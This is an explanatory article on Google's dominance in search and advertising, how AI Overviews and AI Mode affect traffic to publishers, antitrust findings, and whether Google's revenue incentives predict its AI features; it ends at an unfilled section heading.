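# Market concentration in AI platforms and whether dominant firms' incentives predict harm to the open web

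## What did websites and search companies exchange before AI answers?

Most people find things on the web through services run by a few companies. The most important is Google, by far the largest search engine. For most of its history, Google answered a question with a page of links to other people's websites. Since 2024, it has put an AI-written summary above the links for many questions, using material from the same websites. OpenAI, Microsoft and others offer similar answers. These companies are AI platforms, meaning that they put AI answers between users and the sources those answers draw on.

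Website owners and competition regulators worry about AI platforms that are also dominant firms, meaning firms with enough market power to set terms that users, rivals or suppliers cannot easily refuse. They usually argue from incentives that a company that makes its money from advertising on its own pages will use AI to keep people there, and that the websites that lose visitors will shrink, close or put their content behind paywalls. Judging that argument requires knowing what websites and search companies gave each other before AI answers.

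### A trade without a contract

A pool-supply shop might have a web page on why pool water turns green. Google says its search engine works in three steps. First, a crawler, a program called Googlebot, finds the page and copies it. Google's software then analyses the copy and stores it in an index. When somebody types a question, the software matches it against the index and shows the pages it ranks as most relevant. Each result has a title, a link and usually a snippet, which is a line or two of text from the page. The user reads a few snippets and clicks a link. A click on an unpaid result is called an organic click, and visits that reach a site through a link on another service are called its referral traffic.

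The shop now has a visitor and can try to sell some algaecide. A newspaper would show the visitor ads or offer a subscription. Google has already had its chance to earn money from ads on the results page, where advertisers bid for places in an auction and usually pay when somebody clicks. Google needs the websites too, since few people would use a search engine that had nothing worth finding. Economists call websites a complement to search because they make it more valuable. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, describe the old relationship as "fundamentally symbiotic".

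Some sites depended heavily on search traffic. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gathered data from thirteen news and press publishers for its consultation on Google's use of web content. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) reports that Google supplied 37% of these publishers' online referrals, more than all other outside sources together. One publisher projected in an internal document that losing all its organic traffic would cost it about £5 million a year in advertising and subscriptions. The sample is small and covers only one industry, so the 37% can't be generalised to the whole web.

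Snippets, the short extracts shown in search results, were also part of the exchange. In 2019, while campaigning against a European copyright law, Google published research in which removing most of the detail from search results cut traffic to publishers by 45%. Google had an interest in that result, but it makes sense because a little copied text helps a reader decide to visit. AI answers have made a different question pressing: how much text a search engine can copy before the reader no longer needs to visit.

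Websites and search companies never signed an agreement. Google takes no payment for crawling or ranking a page and guarantees neither. In *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI*, the competition-law scholar Singh (2026) reports that Judge Amit Mehta dismissed suits against Google by the education firm Chegg and the magazine owner Penske Media in September 2026, in part because publishers' expectation of traffic did not amount to an agreement. Leaving the law aside, that seems to describe the facts correctly. The exchange lasted because it suited both sides, and Google could change its terms at any time by redesigning the results page, which it alone controls. Singh dates the first such changes to well before AI answers, when Google began to show excerpts and fact boxes that answered some questions on that page.

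### Openness and income

The open web consists of the websites that anyone can publish, link to and read without permission from a platform. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, wrote in *Long Live the Web*, a 2010 article in Scientific American, that nobody has to get approval from a central authority to add a page or make a link. He also warned that a single search engine could grow into a monopoly and so limit innovation.

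The CMA counts anyone who makes content available on the web as a publisher, whether or not they do it for money. That includes a newspaper, a pool shop and a retired chemist who writes about pool water for pleasure. *Some Thoughts on the Open Web* (Nottingham, 2026) lists the reasons people publish openly. Some want advertising revenue or future subscribers, others want a reputation or human contact, and some want to add to a common stock of knowledge. Most have several of these reasons at once. In the old exchange with search companies, the chemist received readers.

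So a policy can help publishers' income and hurt openness, or the reverse. A paywall may keep a newspaper in business, but it takes the newspaper's articles off the open web. If an AI company pays ten large newspapers for their archives, commercial publishing is better off, but the chemist gets nothing. Nottingham, who works on web standards, strongly suspects that forbidding sites to block crawlers would have a very bad net effect, even though such a rule appears to favor openness. Publishing is voluntary, and owners who cannot refuse an unwelcome use can put their pages behind a login.

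Many commercial sites keep their content open only as long as doing so makes money, so a fall in income can lead them to restrict access. It may not, so anyone who argues that lost income will make the web less open has to show that sites would respond this way.

### One question, three kinds of page

Google's *About ads and AI Overviews*, a help page for advertisers, gives the example search "why is my pool green and how do I clean it".

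Someone who types this query sees a page of links and perhaps some ads. The snippets hint at an answer, but the person has to open a site, and probably two or three, to learn the method. The pool shop's site has a fair chance of being one of them.

An AI Overview is an AI-written summary that Google shows on the results page, usually above the links. For the green pool, it might include advice to test the water, clear out debris and vacuum, with links to supporting pages. The shop's ordinary listing still appears lower down. But a person who only wanted to know what to do may stop at the summary. A search that ends without the user clicking on a result is called a zero-click search.

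Google can show ads above or below an Overview wherever the feature is available, and inside it in the United States and eleven other countries. The question about the green pool is hardly a shopping question, but Google explains that its system considers it together with the text of the Overview, detects that the user may be close to buying something, and shows ads for pool vacuum cleaners. The ads are relevant because the Overview recommends vacuuming. On the old page of links, the shop gave the advice and then made the sale, whereas Google now gives the advice itself, partly from the shop's own text, and auctions the ad space beside it.

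Agarwal and Sen ran an experiment in which a browser extension hid Overviews from randomly chosen users. Where Overviews appeared, they cut organic clicks by 38% and had no detectable effect on ad clicks.

AI Mode, Google's conversational search, goes further by replacing the page of links with an AI answer and inviting follow-up questions. The pool owner can ask whether it is safe to swim, then which vacuum to buy, and get more text each time, with some links in it. In May 2026 Google connected the two features, so tapping "Show more" under an Overview now opens AI Mode, 9to5Google reported. By then AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026). AI Mode also carries ads. ChannelNews' *Google Turns Search Into an AI Advertising Engine* (2026) describes formats that place a recommendation labeled "Sponsored" inside the AI's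 list of suggestions. In November, Rijo's *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (2026) reported four sponsored placements in a single answer.

### Training and grounding

Google can use the shop's page for AI in two ways, and they leave the shop in quite different positions.

Before anyone asks about a pool, Google trains a model by using the page's text, along with a vast amount of other text, to adjust the model's internal parameters. The model can then produce sentences about algae and chlorine, but it doesn't store which site the information came from, so it has no particular page to link to.

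Grounding happens when a user asks a question. Google tells site owners that its systems fetch relevant, current pages from the search index and write the answer from what those pages contain, with links to them. The model also runs related searches of its own, a technique called "query fan-out". In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead the model to look up herbicides and ways to remove weeds without chemicals. For the green pool, it might look up algaecides and filter times. The shop's page can therefore be used to answer a question its owner never thought of.

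A site can use Google's opt-out control to withdraw its content from grounding, and Google says the change generally takes a few days. This control does not affect training, which has a separate control, Google-Extended. Even if a site opts out of training, the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* do not require Google to remove content that it has already added to a model. So if the pool shop withdraws, Google can still ground its answer on a competitor's page or use what the model learned earlier. One shop's refusal does Google almost no harm, which is a large part of why websites have a weak bargaining position.

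### A claim that could turn out false

The argument from incentives is easy to state so loosely that nothing could refute it. In a stricter version, anyone who knows a firm's revenue structure beforehand can tell which AI features it will ship, and those features will leave the open web worse off than it would otherwise have been. Revenue structure means the firm's sources of income and what users must do for the firm to earn money from each one.

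This argument depends on three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is only about 50%.

The first link is from a company's incentives to its decisions. It fails if companies with very different incomes ship the same features and treat websites alike, or if a company regularly acts against its own income. AI Mode is already a difficult case for this link. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google gave AI Mode's weaker earnings as one reason for slower growth in search revenue. A forecaster who expected Google to protect each quarter's advertising would have expected more caution. A forecaster who expected Google to accept a loss for a while and then fill the new page with ads would have done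 better. *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Google began taking AI Mode ads outside the United States in the same week. But the second forecast counts only if it was made in advance, because almost any decision can be explained afterward by either a short-run or a long-run incentive.

The second link is that the company's decision reduces traffic to websites. It fails if AI answers leave visits roughly unchanged, or if people search enough more to make up for the lost clicks. Google makes the second argument. In a statement responding to the Penske suit, printed by the Columbia Journalism Review, its spokesperson José Castañeda said that people find Search more helpful with AI Overviews and use it more. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in the number of searches, but they followed each participant for only two weeks, and habits may take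 longer to change.

People most often take the third link, from traffic to harm, for granted. It fails if sites lose visitors but keep publishing much as before, or if nobody misses the pages that vanish. The harm must also affect what people can publish, find and read without permission, and not just a media company's results for the year.

Even if all three links hold, something other than revenue may explain what the companies do. Google cites user demand, saying that people increasingly turn to AI to find information and that Search has to follow. AI Mode's billion users are weak evidence of that demand, because Google put the entrance to AI Mode on a page that people were already visiting. In the experiment by Agarwal and Sen, users who lost their Overviews were as satisfied with search as those who kept them. Another group, whom the extension sent to AI Mode for every search, dropped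 out in large numbers, and many tried to get around it. The participants were paid American desktop users, and a forced switch annoys people whatever it leads to. Still, these results show little sign of strong public demand for AI answers.

Pressure from competitors is harder to separate from revenue as an explanation for companies' decisions. In *Google is remaking Search in ChatGPT's image*, Sims attributes the May 2026 redesign to the threat from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. That is plausible, but a search engine that loses users to a chatbot also loses advertising income, so the two explanations often predict the same decision. They predict different decisions when companies face the same rivals but earn their money differently.

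Technical limits are a third possible explanation. For a time, Google's *AI features and your website* said that AI was "integral to how Search functions", and gave this as the reason site owners could manage it only through the ordinary search controls. Google later announced a separate opt-out for AI features in Search, after the CMA had proposed to require one, so the technical obstacle was less firm for grounding than it had sounded. The CMA's final *Publisher Conduct Requirement* of June 2026 records that Google has also suggested it cannot feasibly separate the model behind its AI features from the one behind the rest of Search, and the new opt-out does not disprove this.

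The last competing explanation is individual choice. A company's finances may leave several options open, and a particular executive or team picks one. In that case, the same company with the same income would have treated websites differently under other managers, and no one could have predicted its choice from its revenue structure alone.

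## How concentrated are the markets for search, advertising and AI assistants?

Google's reasons for redesigning its results page would matter much less if users and websites could easily switch to alternatives. Market concentration, the share of a market's sales or use held by a few firms, is a first indication of whether users and websites can switch easily.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each firm's percentage share and add up the squares. If three search engines have 90%, 5% and 5% of a market, the index is 8,100 + 25 + 25, or 8,150. A single firm with the whole market would score 10,000, and ten firms with equal shares would score 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

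The actual search market is close to this example. Search Engine Journal gives worldwide search shares for March 2026 of 90.01% for Google, 4.98% for Microsoft's Bing and less than 1.5% each for Yahoo, Yandex, DuckDuckGo and Baidu. Those shares produce an index of about 8,130.

A firm with a high market share doesn't necessarily have market power, which is the ability to raise prices or lower quality and keep its customers anyway. A firm with 90% of a market couldn't do that for long if anyone could enter the market next month. Google's own research on a similar question is better evidence of its market power than any concentration index. The CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025) cites a 2020 Google study, which came out in the US search case, indicating that Google could make its search results significantly worse without losing significant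 search revenue.

### What the shares count

Published search market shares are based on quite different measures. StatCounter, the usual source, counts the clicks that search engines send to about 1.5 million websites carrying its tracking code, as Search Endurance's *Search Engine Market Share For 2026* explains. *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* averages StatCounter's monthly figures. The CMA asked the companies how many queries they received, but it publishes many of the answers only as ranges to protect confidential data. For advertising, HackerNoon's *Google Has Monopoly Power In The U.S. Text Ads Market* reprints the figures that the US government and the states suing alongside it gave the court. Colorlib, a weaker source, lists the largest companies' advertising revenue.

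| Market | Share | What was counted | Place and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General search | Google 90.4%, Bing 4.9% | Clicks sent to websites | World, January to September 2026 | *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* |
| General search | Google 89.2% | Queries | US, 2020 | Search ruling, cited by Singh |
| Search engines and AI assistants | Google 70–80% | All queries | UK, June 2025 | CMA |
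| Search engines and AI assistants | Google over 90% | Only queries answered with the help of a search index | UK, June 2025 | CMA |
| AI assistants | ChatGPT 77%, Gemini and Copilot about 25% each | Assistant users who use each one | UK, 2025 | CMA |
| Text ads beside search results | Google 88% | Revenue | US, 2020 | HackerNoon |
| Advertising by Google, Meta and Amazon | Google 53% | Combined revenue of the three | World, 2025 | Calculated from Colorlib |

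StatCounter doesn't count searches that end on the results page, because they send no click to a website. Google now answers many questions on that page, so it sends websites fewer visitors. Its measured share could therefore fall even if nobody has switched to Bing.

Google's share of the UK questions it could have answered probably lies between the two figures for search and assistants combined. Counting every message to ChatGPT understates that share, because many messages ask for a rewritten email or computer code, which nobody would have typed into a search engine. Counting only the answers that used a search index overstates it, because ChatGPT may use only what it learned in training to explain why a pool is green, and Google has still lost a search. Even at 70%, Google alone would add 4,900 points to the concentration index.

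The survey figures for assistants can't be used to calculate the index because many people use more than one assistant. They suggest that this market also has a clear leader, though not Google.

In advertising, most of the disagreement is about which ads belong to the same market. If Google, Meta and Amazon were the only sellers of advertising, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be about 4,150, and including the many smaller sellers would lower it. But a shop that wants to reach people as they search for "pool vacuum" may not regard an Instagram ad as a substitute, which would be a reason to treat search ads as a separate market.

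### What courts and regulators found

In August 2024, Judge Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results. He did not find a monopoly in search advertising as a whole, which includes ads on sites such as Amazon. Google's share of general search had been above 80% since at least 2009 (Singh and Scott Morton, 2025, *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*). He found that Google broke the law by paying phone makers, mobile networks and browser companies to make it the exclusive default, the search engine that a device uses unless its owner changes the setting. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) puts the payment to Apple at an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Google is appealing, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost,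 2026, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*).

The advertising technology case concerned websites more directly. A site that sells ad space needs an ad server, which is software that chooses the ad for each space, and usually an exchange, where advertisers bid for the space. Google owns both an ad server, DFP, and an exchange, AdX. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had forced publishers to use DFP to get proper access to AdX, which many of them needed. Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs supporting the government, notes that Brinkema repeatedly called the arrangement "coercive". Singh and Scott Morton report that she treated this tie as illegal in itself, although courts have become reluctant to apply such a strict rule to technology.

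On 10 October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search and search advertising, which lets the regulator impose rules of conduct for five years. The designation requires substantial market power that is likely to last and a position on which many others depend, but it doesn't accuse Google of wrongdoing. As evidence of market power, the CMA found that no rival search engine had grown materially against Google for at least fifteen years, and that newcomers faced obstacles in reaching users, gathering data, paying for an index and earning money from ads. As evidence that others depend on Google, it noted that more than 200,000 firms had spent over £10 billion on Google search ads in a year. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but for now leaves out Gemini, Google's separate AI assistant.

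Google objected that the CMA had presumed Google's power would last and left the company to disprove it. The CMA denied this, saying it had weighed the evidence on the balance of probabilities. The dispute matters because the prediction that Google's power will last depends largely on how far its advantages in search carry over into AI.

### From search into AI

Default placement is the most expensive of these advantages. The CMA found that in 2024 Google paid between £3 billion and £4 billion for default positions in the UK alone, or 30–40% of its UK search revenue. More than half of its UK queries came through a default setting.

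Google says that device makers choose it because it is the best search engine, and some evidence supports this. Since 2019, owners of new Android phones in the UK have been asked to pick a search engine, and a large majority pick Google. On Windows computers, where Bing is the default in Microsoft's Edge browser, many people install Google's Chrome instead. But among people who stay with Edge, 80% of queries go to Bing, so the default still has a strong effect on people who don't change browsers. Quality also doesn't explain why rivals can't buy the same default positions. Google once calculated that Microsoft would have to give Apple a revenue share of 122%, more than Bing would earn, to match what Google paid.

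AI companies have met the same obstacle. Nick Turley of OpenAI testified that talks with Android phone makers had stalled because the phone makers believed OpenAI couldn't pay as much as Google. Perplexity, a smaller company that sells an AI answer engine, has persuaded Motorola to preload its app, but says phone makers cannot ship it as the default assistant. Google pays Samsung a monthly fee and a share of advertising revenue for preinstalling Gemini. The US court has since restricted exclusive contracts of this kind, but not the payments.

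Search logs are another advantage, because every query and click gives a search engine evidence of which pages people find useful. One of Google's main ranking systems uses thirteen months of this data, and Bing would need more than seventeen years to collect as much. Google argues that the amount of data matters less than this comparison suggests. In 2022, it retrained part of its ranking system on a sample equal to about 5% or 6% of its traffic, and concluded that data volume alone couldn't explain its lead over Bing. The CMA replied that the experiment tested only ranking, not crawling or advertising. It added that Google still uses the full data, which is a weaker point, since a company would keep data that improved its results only slightly if storing it was cheap.

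AI assistants need a search engine to look up current information because their training goes out of date. INET's *AI, Antitrust, and the Future of the Marketplace of Ideas* describes this step, called grounding, as the point where AI companies come to depend on search data, most of which Google holds. The search company Brave told the CMA that building an independent index took fifteen years. OpenAI, Perplexity, Apple and Meta have reportedly all been customers of a firm that copies Google's results. Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data Layered Power* that such advantages compound. A company's own user data, the content it licenses, the pages it copies from the web and the text its models generate each make the others more useful, so a regulator who examines one market at a time will underestimate the company's total advantage.

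When news sites block AI crawlers, they mostly shut out Google's rivals, which unintentionally adds to the advantage Google gets from its own crawler. Singh points out that a publisher can block another AI company's crawler without losing any search traffic, whereas Google uses the same crawler to collect pages for both search and AI. Eight in ten of the world's largest news sites block AI training crawlers, according to a Press Gazette count that Singh and Scott Morton cite. OpenAI told the CMA that such blocks make it harder to build an index. Google's newer opt-out controls reduce its advantage on sites that use them.

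Google can use Android and Chrome to put new products in front of people who haven't sought them out. Chrome was the most-used desktop browser in the UK in December 2024, and browsers of all kinds carry 70–80% of Google's UK queries. Google has built Gemini and AI Mode into Chrome. It can also change the page people already visit, so it doesn't have to persuade them to change a habit, as a rival does. By mid-2025, Google was showing AI Overviews on more UK searches than the total number of queries ChatGPT received for any purpose.

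### Has ChatGPT made the market contestable?

Economists call a market contestable when the threat of new competitors restrains even a very large firm. Google and its supporters say that AI assistants now pose such a threat, and some evidence supports them. ChatGPT's UK queries rose from less than 5% of Google's volume in December 2024 to 10–15% six months later. Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had declined, and linked the decline to AI. Colorlib puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in 2026, and no search engine has threatened Google on this scale in fifteen years.

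The CMA concluded that AI assistants were a limited alternative to search engines. In its survey of UK smartphone owners, 17% said they would most often use an assistant for at least one of four kinds of search, such as finding a product or a simple fact, while 97% said the same of traditional search engines. People who used assistants often went back to a search engine to check the answer or reach a particular site. In September 2025, Judge Mehta likewise found that AI products were "not yet close to replacing" general search engines.

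These findings are based on data from mid-2025, when ChatGPT used a search index for fewer than one query in ten. Assistants have grown a lot since then, and the CMA's survey probably no longer describes people's habits accurately. The reasons for expecting Google to keep its position are less dated. Google had the money, the index and the audience to copy the new product, and it did so with AI Mode.

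The market for users seems more contestable than it was in 2020, because Google now has to change its product to keep them. This doesn't mean Google has lost the power to set terms. Websites may gain nothing from the competition. If Google keeps its users by answering more questions on its own page, stronger competition for users could mean fewer visits to the sites that supplied the answers.

### Buying power over publishers

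Google's market power could affect publishers, who are its suppliers, as well as users. A buyer with market power over its suppliers is called a monopsony. In a standard American example, sugar refiners held down the price of beets, and farmers with no other refinery nearby had to accept it. Google pays nothing for the pages it copies, so its power would show in other terms, such as how much text it may reuse and how many visitors it sends back.

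Singh argued in October 2026 that US antitrust agencies should bring a case on this basis. In her account, Google acquires each page for two separate purposes, to include it in the search index and to train and ground its AI. Publishers can't do without the index, and Google used that need to get the pages for AI as well. Her argument doesn't rely on two claims that failed in the publishers' own lawsuits, that Google had agreed to supply traffic and that AI Overviews are a separate product from Search.

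The longer article by Singh and Scott Morton sets out the legal steps. To show that the two uses are distinct, they point to publishers who license content for AI alone to OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and others, and to the years when Google indexed pages without training AI on them. To show coercion, they cite publishers' repeated requests for a way to refuse. They argue that harm to suppliers is enough, even though Google would answer that AI Overviews benefit users. In a case about a telephone company with power over the owners of pay-phone locations, an appeals court required no proof that callers had been harmed.

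The argument infers Google's power over publishers from its monopoly over people who search. Mehta found that monopoly, but no court has yet accepted the inference. Singh and Scott Morton call the two powers sides of the same coin, but they can differ in size. Google handles about 90% of searches, while the thirteen news publishers in the CMA's sample got 37% of their online referrals from it. Specialized search sites, such as those for flights or hotels, got 30–40% of their traffic from Google on average in 2024, and individual sites ranged from under 10% to over 90%. A site that loses a third of its visitors may well go out of business, so a 37% share of referrals can give Google plenty of power. But Google's share of searches doesn't show how much that power varies from site to site.

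Web pages also differ from beets because a publisher can license an article to OpenAI after Google has copied it, while a farmer can sell a beet only once. Google has power over publishers because it sends them more visitors than any other company can. The new opt-out also weakens Singh's claim that a site must leave the search index to avoid AI use, at least for grounding, though Google still loses little when one site refuses.

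A white paper from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) raises a more basic difficulty. It describes cases in which AI summaries would take traffic from publishers and antitrust law would offer them little or no help. In one, a new AI company with no market power publishes the same kind of summary. Publishers would lose visitors to it as well, so lost traffic alone can't prove that market power caused the harm. Singh would presumably reply that a publisher can block the newcomer's crawler and keep its place in Google's search results. That is a real difference, but blocking helps only if enough other publishers do it too.

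## How does Google's income shape its decisions about AI in search?

Google earns money from ads on its own pages and on other people's websites. A search that ends on the results page can still earn money from ads there, but not from ads on other websites. How much Google loses when fewer people visit those websites depends largely on how much of its ad income comes from them.

### Ads on Google's pages and on other people's

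Alphabet (2026), Google's parent company, reports most of the first kind of income as "Google Search & other", which combines the search engine with Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play store. Its "Google Network" line covers ads that Google places on websites and apps it doesn't own. The table compares the same quarter in three years. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Alphabet (2025), and the latest quarter's figures come from *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

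| Quarter | Search & other | Network | Search & other income per Network dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter, 2024 | $48.5 billion | $7.44 billion | $6.52 |
| Second quarter, 2025 | $54.2 billion | $7.35 billion | $7.37 |
| Second quarter, 2026 | $63.3 billion | $7.30 billion | $8.66 |
| Third quarter, 2026 | $63.4 billion | $7.45 billion | $8.50 |

Between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026, Alphabet's income from Search & other grew by 30%, while its Network income fell by 2%. The same pattern appeared earlier, from 2023 to 2024, when Search & other income rose by $23.1 billion and Network income fell by $953 million. Network income had also fallen in 2023, before Google launched AI Overviews, so AI answers didn't start the decline. It rose by 1.4% in the third quarter of 2026.

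Websites are probably doing worse than Google's Network revenue suggests, because that figure includes ads in mobile apps. AdSense, which places ads mainly on websites, shrank in 2026, while AdMob, which places them in apps, grew. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google showed 14% fewer ads across the Network in the third quarter than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. Fewer visits to websites could explain both changes, but so could changes in Google's policies or in what advertisers want, and Alphabet doesn't separate the causes.

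Google also keeps only a minority of the Network money. Alphabet says most of it goes to the owners of the sites and apps, but it gives no exact share. Its accounts still allow a rough comparison with what Google keeps from Search & other. In the second quarter of 2026, Google paid $16.2 billion in traffic acquisition costs, which include both the payments to site and app owners and the fees to phone makers and browser companies for default placement. If the owners received half of the $7.3 billion in Network revenue, the lowest share that "most" could mean, Google kept about $3.65 billion of it. If all the other payments came out of Search & other, Google kept about $50.7 billion there, or roughly fourteen times as much. The gap is wider if the owners received more than half.

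### The profit from an AI answer

When Google shows an AI answer instead of a plain page of links, its profit changes by the following sum:

**change in profit = P + (g × W) + L − C**

P is the change in what Google keeps from ads on the results page. W is the change in income from Google's ads on the websites people visit, and g is the fraction of that income Google keeps. L is the value of any change in how much people use search later, and C is the extra cost of producing the answer.

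The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 38% fall in clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured. On the old page, 1,000 searches earn Google $30 from ads beside the results. They also lead to 400 visits to websites, half of them to sites with Google ads. Those 200 visits bring in one cent of advertising each, or $2 in total, and Google keeps 30% of that, or 60 cents.

If Google adds an AI Overview to every page, the Overviews remove 38% of the visits, which costs Google 23 cents, and the answers cost $1 to produce. People search 1% more because they like the answers, which is worth 30 cents. The second column of figures adds the assumption that ads inside the Overview raise income on the results page by 5%. The last column is for AI Mode, which is assumed to earn 20% less per search, remove 60% of visits, lead people to search 5% more and cost $2 per 1,000 answers.

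| Change per 1,000 searches (illustrative) | Overview, ad income unchanged | Overview, ad income up 5% | AI Mode, ad income down 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads on the results page (P) | $0.00 | +$1.50 | −$6.00 |
| Google's share of ads on websites (g × W) | −$0.23 | −$0.23 | −$0.36 |
| Later use of search (L) | +$0.30 | +$0.30 | +$1.20 |
| Cost of the answers (C) | −$1.00 | −$1.00 | −$2.00 |
| **Change in profit** | **−$0.93** | **+$0.57** | **−$7.16** |

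If Google's share of ads on websites doubled or disappeared, none of the three totals would switch between a gain and a loss. Income on the results page usually determines whether Google gains or loses, because a small percentage change in that $30 is larger than a large percentage change in the 60 cents from website ads. In the first column, Google would break even if results-page income rose by about 3%. If that income didn't change, Google would need about 4% more searches later to cover the cost of the answers.

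Alphabet's actual accounts support the same conclusion. Suppose every Google Network ad, which appears on other companies' sites and apps, depended on a visit from Google Search, and AI Overviews removed 38% of those visits. Google would lose at most $1.4 billion a quarter, which it could recover by increasing the revenue it keeps from Search & other by less than 3%. The true loss must be far smaller, because many people reach these sites and apps without using Google.

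Google's calculation leaves out most of what websites lose. In the first column, site owners lose 53 cents in payments from Google and anything the missing visitors would have spent on subscriptions or algaecide, and Google has no direct financial reason to count either loss.

The table compares AI Mode with the old page of links as if every user would otherwise have stayed there. If some would have left for ChatGPT, the old page would have earned less than $30.60. With the invented numbers, AI Mode is the better financial choice once Google expects to lose more than 23% of these searches without it. Competition may therefore lead a company that cares only about advertising income to launch a product that earns less per search.

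### What Google's results say about each term

Agarwal and Sen's result on ad clicks suggests that the first term is close to zero for AI Overviews. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors in 2025 that searches with Overviews earned money at about the same rate as searches without them.

Google partly blames its slower growth on AI Mode earning less than ordinary search, but it hasn't said how much less. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) records that growth in Search & other revenue rose from 12% in the second quarter of 2025 to 19% in the first quarter of 2026. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, chief executive Sundar Pichai reported 17% growth for the next quarter, and growth then fell to 12%. Most of that last drop came from ad clicks, whose growth slowed from 13% to 8%, while the average price per click kept rising by 3% or 4%.

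This is a real slowdown, but search income was growing no faster in mid-2025, when AI Mode had only just launched to the American public. Landymore (2026) is more pessimistic in *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, which draws on New York Times reporting and describes a marketer who cut a client's monthly spending on search ads from $2,000 to $500 because AI took up so much of the results page. This is only one client, so it may not reflect how most advertisers reacted. Landymore also notes that search advertising fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. That happened largely because Google's cloud computing business grew faster. Its revenue rose by 103% in a year, according to Huamani (2026) in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*.

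The evidence on later use comes mostly from Google. Pichai said in April 2026 that people were coming back to Search more, and in October that the number of queries was growing at its fastest rate in five years, but he gave no figure for that growth. AI Mode also invites follow-up questions, so a task that used to take one search may now produce several queries without any extra chance to sell an ad. Agarwal and Sen found no increase in searches from Overviews in their short experiment.

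Google's costs are the hardest factor to estimate from outside. In February 2023, Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with an AI model probably cost ten times as much as a standard search. Alphabet raised its capital spending from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025, and in Google's *Q4 earnings call* Pichai forecast $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026. The data centers also serve cloud customers and other products, so outsiders can't work out the cost of an AI answer in search from these totals. Pichai said on the same call that Google was running its Gemini models much more efficiently, so the cost of a single answer has probably fallen a good deal since Hennessy's estimate, even though total spending has grown.

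### From caution to AI Mode

Google demonstrated a conversational AI model called LaMDA in May 2021, but had not made it generally available when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Soon afterward, Google employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said the company had to move more cautiously than a start-up because wrong answers posed a greater risk to its reputation.

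Advertising income was also a reason for caution. As long as no rival offered AI answers, adding them would have raised Google's cost per search without winning many new users. Either motive, or both, could have caused the delay. Dean's explanation is plausible, but executives have an obvious reason to talk to their staff about accuracy rather than profit margins.

Competition can explain why Google suddenly sped up its work on AI in search. Revenue alone can't, because Google's income came from the same ads before and after ChatGPT appeared. Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine in February 2023. That May, Google announced AI summaries in search as an experiment for volunteers, called Search Generative Experience (SGE). In May 2024 it launched them for the American public as AI Overviews.

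Google may have tested for a year between those dates to protect its advertising, since that gave it time to check that the summaries didn't reduce ad clicks. The testing also gave it time to improve the answers, although within days of the launch users were sharing an Overview that suggested putting glue on pizza. Google may have been weighing pressure from rivals to launch sooner against the risk of mistakes, which was a reason to wait longer.

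Revenue explains the ads in Google's AI search features much better than competition does. Google announced tests of ads in AI Overviews about a week after the feature's American launch and began showing them on phones there in October 2024. ChatGPT had no ads until 2026, so Google wasn't copying it. If anything, competition for users was a reason to keep the new feature free of ads. Google also announced ad tests for AI Mode in May 2025, within days of opening it to all American users. The announcements came so quickly partly because Google holds its annual event for advertisers in the same month as its developer conference. But anyone who knew how Google makes money could have predicted that both features would carry ads.

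Revenue is a worse guide to why Google launched AI Mode. By the third quarter of 2025, AI Mode had more than 75 million daily users, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, and Google was telling investors that it increased the total number of queries. Google promoted AI Mode even though it earned less per search. Fear of rivals and an expectation of higher income later could each explain this. Distinguishing between them would require Google's own forecast of how many searches it would have lost without AI Mode.

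The changes announced on 19 May 2026, which connected Overviews to AI Mode, went further in the same direction. They move people from Overviews, where ads earn about as much as before, to AI Mode, where ads earn less. Growth slowed afterwards, which supports Sims's explanation that Google was responding to competition from chatbots over the idea that it simply wanted quick income. The redesign didn't necessarily cause the slowdown, however, since Schindler called AI Mode's lower earnings only one factor.

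Alphabet's shares fell about 12.6% the day after its October results, a loss of nearly $500 billion in market value. Search was not the only reason, as Alphabet had also reported an $8.7 billion loss on its investments. Google was taking AI Mode's ads abroad and, in the United States, introducing what it calls multi-turn ads, which can appear as a conversation continues. Abu-Fadel points out that nobody outside Google can yet tell how quickly these formats will close the gap with ordinary search.

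Over this whole period, competition has predicted which AI features Google launches and when better than advertising has, though advertising has better predicted what Google then does with them. A forecast based only on revenue would have been right about the ads but mostly wrong about when features launched.

### What Google considered offering publishers

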